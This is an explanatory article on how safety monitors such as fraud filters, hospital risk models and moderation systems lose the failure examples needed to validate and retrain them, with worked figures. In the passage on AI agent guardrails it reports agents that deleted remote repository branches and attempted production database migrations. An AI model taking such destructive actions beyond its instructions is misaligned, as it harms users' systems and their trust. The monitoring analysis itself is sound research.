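# Safety Monitors That Lose Their Failure Examples by Preventing Harm

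## How does preventing harm remove the evidence a monitor needs?

A safety monitor is a classifier, filter or risk score whose output leads a person or an automatic system to prevent a harm. Banks and online shops use monitors to check card payments, hospitals to check patients' records, and social media companies to check posts and comments. A newer kind checks the commands issued by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

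In most monitors, a model scores how likely each case is to be harmful, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system acts. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes a Facebook system of this sort for comments that incite violence. It scores each comment between 0 and 1, hides those above one threshold, and deletes those above a higher threshold and warns their authors. Other monitors may decline a payment or call a doctor to the bedside. Lowering the threshold stops more harm but also more harmless cases.

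The people who run a monitor need failure examples, which are recorded cases where the harm occurred or would have occurred without intervention. They use them to retrain the monitor, because a model fitted to old cases becomes less accurate as fraudsters change their methods and patient populations shift. They also use them to validate the monitor by checking its output against cases whose true status is known. For example, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in outside tests, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. The testers could calculate the 67% only because they knew which patients had sepsis.

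A monitor that works well shortens that list.

### A worked example with 100,000 cases

Suppose 100,000 payments reach a fraud filter and 1,000 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. The filter blocks 900 of the harmful payments and 990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Allowed | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

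Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (900 out of 1,000, or 90%). The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share it misses (10%). Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (900 out of 1,890, or about 48%). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (990 out of 99,000, or 1%). More than half of the blocks here are mistakes, even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, because harmless payments outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

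In practice the operator cannot fill in this table. Once the filter is running, 98,110 payments go through and cardholders later dispute 100 of them. All 100 are misses, because the filter stopped every harmful payment it recognized. Someone who calculates recall from recorded harms alone will therefore get zero, even though the filter stops nine in ten frauds.

The same record also fits a useless filter, so an operator can't safely dismiss that figure. If only 100 of the 100,000 payments were harmful, and the filter missed all of them while blocking 1,890 payments from honest customers, the operator would again see 98,110 payments go through and 100 disputes. True recall is 90% in the earlier case and zero in this one, but the operator can't distinguish them from the outcomes alone.

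The gap comes down to one number. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a formula for recall after deployment that, in terms of counts, reads:

recall = 1 − (harms among unflagged cases ÷ harms that would have occurred without the monitor)

The operator can observe the numerator, which is 100 in both versions of the example. The denominator is a count of counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened under the action that nobody took. Recall is 90% if the denominator is 1,000 and zero if it is 100. The operator can use the number of harms from before launch as the denominator only if nothing else has changed since. Ansari and colleagues call this assumption untestable because the monitor masks the labels needed to test it, and they expect it to fail often in hospitals, where treatments and patients keep changing.

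### Four ways to lose the evidence

A blocked payment has no outcome to record, because a cardholder cannot dispute a purchase that never went through. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data that record outcomes only for cases somebody allowed to proceed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits the term to *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The share of cases without outcomes can be large. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set from the online marketplace eBay with about 2.06 million approved payments, each with a known fraud result, and about 3.91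 million payments that an older system had blocked, none with a result. The paper describes the approved payments as narrower and lower-risk than the traffic a filter has to handle.

Some companies assume that the monitor was right and label blocked cases as fraud when they train the next model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of bias in fraud models, describes this as common practice, although nobody can confirm that a blocked account opening was fraudulent. In the worked example, this would add 1,890 cases labeled as fraud to the training data, including 990 honest customers, and the new filter would learn to block people like them.

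Hospitals face a different problem, because a patient flagged as high-risk still has an outcome, but the warning may have changed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. A patient's score is high, clinicians immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The file now shows a high predicted risk followed by no event, just as it would after a false alarm. This is an altered label, a record of "no harm" that exists because the warning led to a successful intervention.

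The effect grows as treatment improves. Suppose the 100,000 cases are patients, and treatment prevents harm in 80% of the 900 the model correctly flags. Then 180 flagged patients still come to harm, along with the 100 the model missed. Apparent recall is 180 out of 280, or 64%, and apparent precision is under 10%. If a better treatment prevents 95% of those harms, apparent recall drops to 31% and apparent precision to about 2%, even though the model hasn't changed.

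Doctors and statisticians often call such a model a victim of its own success. The phrase goes back to *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019), which argued that the more effective a model and its intervention are at improving outcomes, "the faster a model will appear to degrade". Ansari and colleagues simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They assumed that its alerts prompted extra treatments and changed the outcome wherever a treatment would have worked. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the standard measures of accuracy fell, although every prediction stayed the same. A hospital that mistook this fall for a real decline might retire a useful model. It might also refit the model to the new records, but Lenert and colleagues warn that this may not always be the best response, and later studies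 have measured the damage refitting can do.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that where clinicians closely follow a model's advice, poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success and a reason to use the model more widely. It could be such a sign only if someone already knows that the treatment works and that the flagged patients were in danger, because clinicians who treat patients flagged by false alarms will also see few bad outcomes.

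On platforms, some failure examples never occur because moderation deters the people who would cause the harm. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. They compared comments that scored just above and just below a threshold, which were nearly alike except in how the system treated them. Users whose comments the system deleted later broke the rules less. In threads of 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects. The deterred users gradually went back to commenting about as often as before, so they mostly gave up rule-breaking, which would have supplied future failure examples.

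One weakness of that result is that the researchers measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who had learned to phrase threats in ways the system missed could appear to have stopped making them. Fraud teams regularly see this kind of adaptation. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, reports that fraudsters tend to make fewer of the attacks that get caught and more of the attacks that succeed, and occasionally retry an old method to see whether the filter still stops it. When the failures come from an AI agent, its developer can directly cause the same decline in caught failures by training the next version not to repeat a mistake.

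Deterrence also makes a before-and-after comparison of losses overstate a filter's recall. Suppose fraud attempts fall from 1,000 to 400 because word has spread about the filter, and 100 still get through. Losses are down by 90%, and an operator could easily report that as the recall. But the filter stopped 300 of the 400 remaining attempts, so its recall on them is 75%.

The last kind of loss occurs because reviewers have limited time and spend it on the cases the monitor flagged, so nobody finds the misses. In medicine this is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only to men whose result is above a cut-off, so they know little about cancer in men below it. The review *Diagnostic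 Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) notes that checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high. In the worked example, reviewers who inspect the 1,890 blocked payments and classify each one correctly will confirm 900 frauds and find no misses, for an apparent recall of 100%, whereas the same filter had a recall of zero when its operator counted only disputes.

An AI agent that takes food and drink orders provides an extreme case. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the automatic gate that passes or fails each of the agent's test conversations. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the full transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. A team that reviewed only failed conversations would have had none to read. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula used in epidemiology, corrects a reported rate for a test's known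 errors, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not work when the reported rate is zero.

The defects were not especially hard to detect, since a language model that scored 220 conversations had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. But the developers had never connected those scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The finding is therefore better evidence of how one company set up its system than of what automatic judges can detect. The team still needed people to read unflagged conversations to learn how much the gate had missed.

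Adding more checkers helps only if they do not all miss the same things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of screening research papers for relevance. A later run with the model GPT-5.4 kept 13 papers that all four of the original workflows had dropped. Eleven were clearly irrelevant on a second look, but the researchers could not rule out the other two from their titles and abstracts. The usual recall calculation would not have counted those two.

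### Outcomes and judgements

How much evidence a monitor loses by preventing harm depends on the kind of label its operator needs. An outcome label, such as a disputed payment, a loan default or a death, becomes known only if events are allowed to proceed. A reviewer can give a judged label by inspecting the case itself, even after the monitor has blocked it. For example, a moderator can read a deleted comment and decide whether it incites violence, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone else saw it.

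Many AI agent guardrails are in the same position. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a classifier for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The classifier reviews each action before it runs and blocks the risky ones, such as mass deletion of files. A blocked deletion has no outcome, but an engineer with a log of the attempt can still compare the command with what the user asked for. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior, which includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another that attempted migrations against a production database. An engineer could recognize either as a mistake from the instruction and the command alone.

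Selective labels and altered labels are therefore mainly a problem for outcome labels, rather than labels based on content. A reviewer can still read a blocked comment, and intervening does not change its text. Deterrence and one-sided review affect both kinds of label, since a reviewer cannot judge a comment that nobody wrote or a transcript that nobody opened.

Some cases fall between the two kinds. A fraud investigator can inspect a blocked payment, but Tax and colleagues say this leaves only a suspicion without documented evidence, and they do not count such payments as labeled. They add that investigators sometimes overlook well-hidden fraud even in cases they examine. Experts can also estimate a missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose neurological recovery could not be observed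 because of earlier treatment decisions, and it relies on specialists to estimate what would have happened. The paper calls these estimates imperfect guesses and evaluates the uncertain patients separately from those whose outcome is certain. That seems right, because a specialist's forecast of a recovery that never had the chance to happen is much weaker evidence than a moderator's reading of a comment.

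### The evidence that survives

Misses still happen, and someone usually notices them eventually, though Tax and colleagues say that fraud reports can take days or weeks to arrive. Ansari and colleagues show that interventions do not distort the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that turn out harmless, as long as the monitor influences care only through its alerts. In the worked example that share is 99.9%, which is less impressive than it looks because 99% of payments would have been harmless with no filter.

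Missed frauds make poor training material on their own because they are the hard cases. Each of the 100 misses scored below the threshold because it closely resembled an honest purchase, and some came from people who chose their method to get past the filter. The 900 blocked frauds were easier to recognize, so a developer who has only the misses has no recent examples of the ordinary fraud that the filter must keep stopping.

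The surviving records are also more useful for testing a stricter replacement than a more lenient one. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether a new model was right to refuse loans that a human officer had approved. They could not show whether it was right to approve loans that the officer had refused, because those loans were never made. Similarly, a fraud team can find out whether a stricter filter would have caught some of the 100 misses, and how many honest customers it would have turned away. It cannot find out from outcomes how many of the 1,890 blocked payments a more lenient filter could safely let through.

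The other remaining failure examples date from before the launch, when all 1,000 harms per 100,000 cases occurred and were recorded. Ansari and colleagues write that the only true measurements of a model's performance come from this period. But these examples become outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually an implicit one, because patients, treatments and ways of measuring all change. Developers can add artificial failures, or real ones if they are willing to let some harm through. According to Tax and colleagues, many online businesses collect real failures by approving a fixed percentage of payments regardless of the filter's output and paying for the fraud among them.

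## What goes wrong when a monitor learns from data it has changed?

An operator who keeps using altered records can misjudge the existing monitor and can also fit a worse one. The first error made the hospital model in the earlier example look worse as treatment improved. A short formula gives the size of this error.

### Scoring the monitor

Suppose a hospital's model has a true recall of s, doctors treat every patient it flags, and treatment prevents a share e of the harms that would otherwise occur. Of all the patients who would have come to harm without the model, a share s(1 − e) come to harm despite the flag and the treatment. The model misses a further share, 1 − s. Recorded harms are the sum of the two, which simplifies to 1 − se, so:

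apparent recall = s(1 − e) ÷ (1 − se)

With a true recall of 0.9, apparent recall is 0.82 if treatment prevents half of the harms and 0.47 if it prevents nine in ten. Apparent precision is the true precision multiplied by (1 − e). In the earlier example with 100,000 patients, apparent precision is 24% in the first case and about 5% in the second, instead of the true 48%.

Recall and precision therefore decline at different speeds. When treatment prevents half of the harms, recall loses less than a tenth of its value and precision loses half. The false-alarm rate hardly changes. Even when treatment prevents nine in ten harms, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.8%, because the 810 patients saved are added to 990 real false alarms among almost 100,000 patients without a recorded harm. A hospital that tracks only the false-alarm rate could easily miss the problem, while one that tracks precision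 would see it appear to collapse.

The formula assumes that doctors treat everyone the model flags. If they treat only some of those patients, e should be the share of flagged harms that the hospital prevents. Anyone who knows e can solve the formula for the true recall. Hospitals seldom know e, though statistical corrections can sometimes narrow the range of possible values.

Altered labels also affect calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. In the example, the flagged patients have an average risk of 48% without treatment. If treatment prevents nine in ten harms, only about 5% are harmed, and the model appears to overstate their risk tenfold. Balcarcel and colleagues call this an illusion. The usual response is to recalibrate or refit the model, which leads to the second kind of error.

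### Retraining on treated patients

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a hospital replaces its risk score with a new one fitted to recent records. The paper calls this naive updating; a more common name is naive retraining. The first score estimates the chance of harm given a patient's characteristics, written E[Y | X] in the notation of causal inference. The second estimates the chance of harm given those characteristics and the treatment that the first score prompted, written E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]. Here Y is the harm, X is what the hospital knows about the patient, and do(ρ₀) means that somebody calculated the first score and gave it to the doctors.

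The second score can describe last year's patients accurately and still be dangerous. Once it replaces the first, doctors no longer see the high scores that led them to treat. Liley and colleagues give the example of flu vaccination. A risk assessment in an unvaccinated population leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and an assessment based on the new records makes vaccination look unnecessary. Their other example is a score for emergency hospital admissions that identifies a certain drug as a risk factor. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. A new score, fitted to the prescriptions at the start of the year and the admissions that followed, will understate the drug's danger.

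The error can also reverse at each update. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of harm without treatment, doctors treat anyone with a score above 20%, and treatment cuts that risk by 90%. The first model gives these patients a score of 50%, so doctors treat them and 5% come to harm. The second model, fitted to those outcomes, gives them a score of 5%, so nobody treats them and 50% come to harm. The third model gives them 50% again. Patients in every other period go without an effective treatment, even though each model accurately describes the data it was fitted to.

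If doctors respond more gently, the scores can settle. Suppose doctors adjust treatment to the score, so that a score of 50% removes half of the risk and a score of 25% removes a quarter. Successive models then give scores of 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25%, eventually settling at one third. At that score, the model correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors respond to its prediction. Liley and colleagues prove that exactly one such score exists when the response varies smoothly. Successive scores approach it if small changes in the score cause only small changes in risk, but eventually alternate between two values if the response near it is too strong.

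A score that settles is not necessarily good for patients. In the gentle example, the risk would have stayed at 25% if the hospital had never updated the original score, but it is 33% under the settled score. The settled system also uses less treatment, so it might be the better choice if treatment is expensive or harmful, but retraining does not account for either possibility. Liley and colleagues define the hospital's real aim as preventing as much harm as possible within a fixed treatment budget, and they construct a case in which naive retraining converges on a score that does not achieve this.

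A hospital may also reject a better modeling method because it appears to do worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first model that assigned one risk to each of two groups of patients. Its predictions were off by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, which can give each patient a different risk, had an average error of 0.056 when nobody acted on the predictions. But when the researchers fitted it to patients whom doctors had treated in response to the crude model, its error was 0.197, measured against the risk those treated patients faced. Someone comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would conclude that the crude method was better. The researchers recommend testing both models on data from the same period, which helps to separate the effect of treatment from the quality of the method.

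These results assume that each new model uses only the latest period's data, that each period has new patients, and that the underlying causes of harm stay the same. Real developers often keep older records, which would reduce the swings, but they then have to decide why the old and new records disagree. Naive retraining in effect always assumes that patients or diseases have changed, in which case the developer should trust the new data. But if the model caused the difference by preventing harm, the old data are a better guide to untreated risk.

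Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score and adding a new one. Doctors would respond first to the original score and then to a second score that estimates the remaining risk. This avoids the central misunderstanding in naive retraining, because the new score applies to the same treated patients who supplied its data. Under simplified conditions, repeatedly adding scores brings all patients toward the same level of risk. But the cost of treatment has no upper limit, and for some plausible responses the scores become chaotic. Their other suggestions include modeling the treatment explicitly and keeping a holdout set of patients without scores.

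Naive retraining is harmless if nobody acts on the predictions. Some surgical risk scores, for example, can be used just to tell patients their chances, but this exception cannot apply to a safety monitor.

### When repeated retraining settles

The same problem occurs outside medicine, and computer scientists study it as performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020 for models that change the population they make predictions about. A lender's model, for instance, can lead applicants to alter their finances or just how they fill in the form. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the main result, which gives the conditions under which a developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will arrive at a stable model. A stable model has the lowest prediction error on the data that its own use produces,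 so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities: ε, how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount; β, how strongly a shift in the data affects the direction in which training pushes the model; and γ, how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. If the ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to that model. So retraining settles if people react mildly to changes in the model and the data clearly favor one version of it.

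Many safety monitors may not meet these conditions, because they act at a threshold and a tiny change in the model can move many cases across it. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that such jumps can violate the assumption about ε. The hospital that treated everyone with a score above 20% and no one below it is an extreme case, and its scores never settled.

A stable model can also be far from the best one, which in this framework is the model with the lowest error after everyone has reacted to it. A stable model only has to outperform other models on the data it has already produced, and another model might do much better on the data it would produce if deployed. Developers usually cannot find that model by retraining alone, because they would have to deploy it to see how well it does. Both definitions also concern the accuracy of predictions, not the amount of harm, so a model that leads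 doctors to give up on patients it predicts will do badly could still count as very accurate.

### Training only on accepted cases

The convergence result also requires the developer to see the outcome of every case, a requirement that fraud filters and lenders do not meet. Valdrighi and colleagues use a very small example to show what can happen when outcomes exist only for accepted cases.

Suppose a lender's applicants would all repay. Nine in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum of, say, 5. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^θ) for group A and 1/(1 + e^−θ) for group B, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is at least 50%. At θ = 0, the estimate is 50% for everyone, so the lender approves all applicants. At θ = 5, the estimate is more than 99% for group B and less than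 1% for group A.

With every outcome available, the average training error is:

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^−θ)

This increases with θ, so the best available setting is 0. If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only group B, and all of them repay. The first term disappears from the training error because the lender has no outcomes for group A, and the remaining term shrinks as θ increases. Retraining therefore moves θ to 5, the allowed value furthest from the best setting. The lender now refuses 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and it has no data showing that these refusals are mistakes.

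No applicant in this example changes in response to the model, so the whole error comes from selective labels. The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has only one adjustable number, so raising the estimate for group B lowers the estimate for group A, which a more flexible model could avoid. A lender that started at exactly 0 would also see every outcome and stay there. The example proves that training on accepted cases can go as wrong as possible, but a fraud team cannot use it to estimate how large its own error is likely to be. The payments company Stripe did get a poor fraud model when it retrained on data that its existing filter had shaped.

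Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses what the lender knows about rejected applicants, which is everything except the outcome. For accepted applicants, training proceeds as usual. For each rejected applicant, the developer sets a lowest plausible chance of repayment, l, and a highest, u, and then trains the model against the less favorable end of that range. The expected error for a rejected applicant changes in a straight line with the chance of repayment, so the worst value always lies at one end. To keep the calculation smooth, the method replaces this worst value with a slightly higher one:

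worst-case error = error if the applicant defaults + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Here Δ is the error if the applicant repays minus the error if the applicant defaults.

A narrower range brings the result closer to what full information would give. Valdrighi and colleagues narrow it by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment. Suppose the chance can differ by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants. If accepted applicants one unit away from a rejected applicant repay 70% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance lies between 55% and 85%. Under the assumptions of the convergence result, the model stays within a fixed distance of the stable model that full labels would produce, but they do not prove that it ever stops changing.

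They tested the method in a simulated lending market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 observations in each of 400 rounds. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was 16% to 24%. The method came closer to the full-information model than any alternative they tried. Training on accepted applicants alone left a larger gap, and a technique that reused data from earlier models left almost the same gap. A doubly robust estimator, which combines predictions of the missing outcomes with weights for how likely each case's outcome was to be observed, diverged. The researchers suggest that a strict threshold breaks the estimator's assumptions, since applicants below it have no chance of acceptance.

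The main weakness is that a real lender cannot learn the figure of 0.15 from accepted applicants, because two populations could behave identically above the threshold and very differently below it. The researchers knew the figure because they had built the simulated market. A lender could ask experts for a cautious upper limit, or approve some applicants at random and estimate the figure from them. When the researchers tried random approvals, 200 of them gave an average estimate of 0.46, and 10,000 gave 0.21. Estimates that are too high preserve the guarantee but widen the ranges, which makes the method less useful.

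The assumption seems especially doubtful for fraud. Someone using a stolen card tries to make the payment look like an honest customer's, so two payments that look similar in the data may have very different chances of being fraudulent. A fraud team would need a limit much larger than 0.15 or a very detailed description of each payment, and it would probably still have to let some payments through to check.

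### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to measure the damage from retraining. The study used data from about 130,000 real intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and simulated the interventions. Its models used patients' demographics, vital signs and laboratory results to predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

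For the retraining experiment, the researchers divided the admissions into ten successive periods. They trained a model on one period, then simulated using it in the next by changing some recorded deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on its warnings. They retrained the model with the changed records included and repeated the process. The number of changes depended on what they call the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that doctors follow and that prevent the outcome. At a rate of 0.05, one in 20 correctly flagged deaths becomes a survival. The researchers tried rates from 0 to 0.75, and after every update they reset the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of deaths.

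They measured the results partly with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also reported specificity, the share of harmless cases the model leaves unflagged, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

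With the Boston data and an effective intervention rate of just 0.05, a single round of retraining had the following effect on the model that predicted death:

| Measure | No intervention | After one retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Specificity at 90% recall | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The precision–recall figure summarizes the model's precision across all levels of recall. The last row shows that the share of surviving patients who set off false alarms rose from 56% to 73%. Performance leveled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as Liley and colleagues' argument would predict. Shuffling the admission dates made little difference, which suggests that gradual changes in the patients were not the cause. The Mount Sinai data showed similar trends.

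These losses are large for so few prevented deaths. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, the version published in 2023, reports that the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the top of that range.

### How much of the loss comes from prevented deaths?

The simulation also adds deaths. Vaid and colleagues reasoned that a low score might lead staff to neglect a patient who then dies, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had not flagged. Their headline figures include both the added and the prevented deaths, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a monitor's success.

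A rough calculation suggests that neglect has a large effect at the lowest intervention rate, 0.05. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model flags 90 of them, and intervention prevents 4.5 of those deaths. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also leaves 396 survivors unflagged, and neglect turns about four of them into deaths. The records therefore contain nearly as many deaths caused by neglect as deaths prevented, which is odd for a successful model.

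The two changes also affect the threshold differently. Without neglect, the original model would still flag 85.5 of the 95.5 remaining deaths, or 89.5%, so the hospital would barely need to lower the threshold. With neglect, the model would flag 85.5 of 99.5 deaths, or 86%. To get back to 90%, the hospital would have to lower the threshold enough to flag a group of patients who look healthy, which would produce many more false alarms. This calculation leaves out how altered labels change the retrained model, so it cannot show exactly how much of the loss is due to neglect.

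Two of the study's other results support the same conclusion. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at an intervention rate of 0.05 and to 0.41 at a rate of 0.5. The tenfold increase in the rate added only 0.07 to a loss of 0.12, with the rate of neglect unchanged. In the second result, removing patients whose warnings had been followed failed to restore specificity. This attempted remedy took the prevented deaths out of the training data but left the neglected patients in.

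Vaid and colleagues write that retraining can impair a model with little or no neglect, and the theory gives good reason to believe them. But the fall from 0.82 to 0.74 is weak evidence of how much damage a few prevented deaths would do on their own. They also left earlier label changes in place when they evaluated each retrained model, so part of the apparent decline may be a scoring error of the kind the recall formula describes.

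### One model spoils another's data

A hospital's use of one model can damage the training data for another model it has never used. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model for acute kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing the injury sometimes prevents a death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Simulated use of the kidney model changed 18 of those deaths to survivals at an effective intervention rate of 0.05, and 185 at a rate of 0.5.

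The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the lower rate and to 0.54 at the higher one. The precision–recall measure fell from 0.23 to 0.20 and then to 0.16. AUROC fell much less, from 0.86 to 0.83 at most. Neglect probably contributes less here, because the researchers applied it only to 1% of the kidney injuries that the first model missed. But altered labels alone do not easily explain why specificity fell five points with the first 18 changed deaths and only four more with the next 167, though small differences in these figures may be partly noise.

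A developer is less likely to notice this kind of damage than the damage from retraining. Someone building a model to predict death may not know that doctors were using a kidney model when the hospital collected the records. Vaid and colleagues add that the effects can accumulate, because sepsis, pneumonia and kidney injury can all lead to death and a hospital may have a separate model for each.

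Both experiments tested two corrections. One added a variable that marks patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and the other removed those patients from the training data. In the retraining experiment, the corrections mostly restored the precision–recall measure but not specificity. In the second experiment, they helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

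Each correction also has a practical drawback. Models tended to rely too heavily on the added variable and then did worse on new patients. Removing patients makes deaths even rarer in the training data, and it requires the hospital to know which warnings its doctors followed. Without that record, the developer may have to discard everyone the model flagged, including most of the high-risk patients the model could learn from. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend recording how and when doctors act on predictions. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to introduce such tracking promptly.

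A third experiment ran two models at the same time. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and an earlier prediction from the other model may no longer apply. Each model made 23,053 predictions. When doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, fewer than 150 predictions from either model became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 5,841 kidney injury predictions and 6,962 death predictions became invalid, and each model's effective accuracy fell by more than a quarter. The remedy is to recalculate every prediction after a change in treatment, which is simpler in principle than repairing old labels but requires new tests.

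Vaid and colleagues say that diagnostic models are not affected by altered labels, because treatment cannot change what condition a patient had when doctors collected the data. Treatment does not change the diagnosis made from an existing scan, just as deleting a comment does not change a moderator's judgement of it. But a diagnostic model can still alter the data for later prognostic models. If it moves the sickest patients to the front of the queue, they are treated sooner, and severe illness becomes less likely to end badly.

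### Evidence from working hospitals

All of these figures come from simulations. Balcarcel and colleagues describe evidence and guidance on updating clinical models as scarce, and their own examples are hypothetical. Evidence may be scarce partly because researchers often end their studies before the damage would appear. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies and found that only two evaluated a tool after deployment. One of those two consisted of interviews with 16 clinicians about alerts and workflow, which could not show whether retraining had made a model worse.

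Retraining can also work well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* studied a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over a simulated period from 2018 to 2023, the original model had an average AUROC of 0.875. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave almost the same result. This gain is expected if the predictions did not influence who was admitted, as is usual when researchers test a model on old records. A hospital therefore has to weigh the accuracy it would lose by never updating its models against the risk of learning from altered labels. Which is larger depends on how quickly its patients change and how often its doctors act on the warnings.

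### When accuracy holds up and patients do worse

In the cases so far, a successful monitor looks worse than it is. A model can also look accurate because its harmful advice makes its predictions come true.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment called ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem cell transplant, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. Other transplant patients are also denied ECMO and die, and after retraining, the model estimates that such patients have no chance of survival. If the treatment improves in the meantime, the hospital will not find out, because these patients never receive it.

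A successful warning changes the label by preventing harm, but here the model caused the death it predicted by discouraging treatment. Because the patient did die, every standard check will count the prediction as correct.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumor. Patients with slow-growing tumors live longer, and the hospital now treats only them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most, and the survival gap between the two groups widens, so the model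 separates them even better than before.

Suppose the groups are equally large and, when everyone is treated, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 50% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. The model's AUC is then 0.60. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%, and the AUC rises to 0.70. A hospital that judged the new policy by AUC would consider it an improvement.

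Suppose a hospital that has never treated patients for a particular risk introduces an ordinary safety monitor to predict it. Half of the patients have a 40% risk of harm and the others have a 10% risk, which again gives an AUC of 0.70. Doctors treat the high-risk group and reduce its risk to 15%. The AUC falls to 0.56, although acting on the monitor's predictions has prevented more than half of the harm in that group.

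van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
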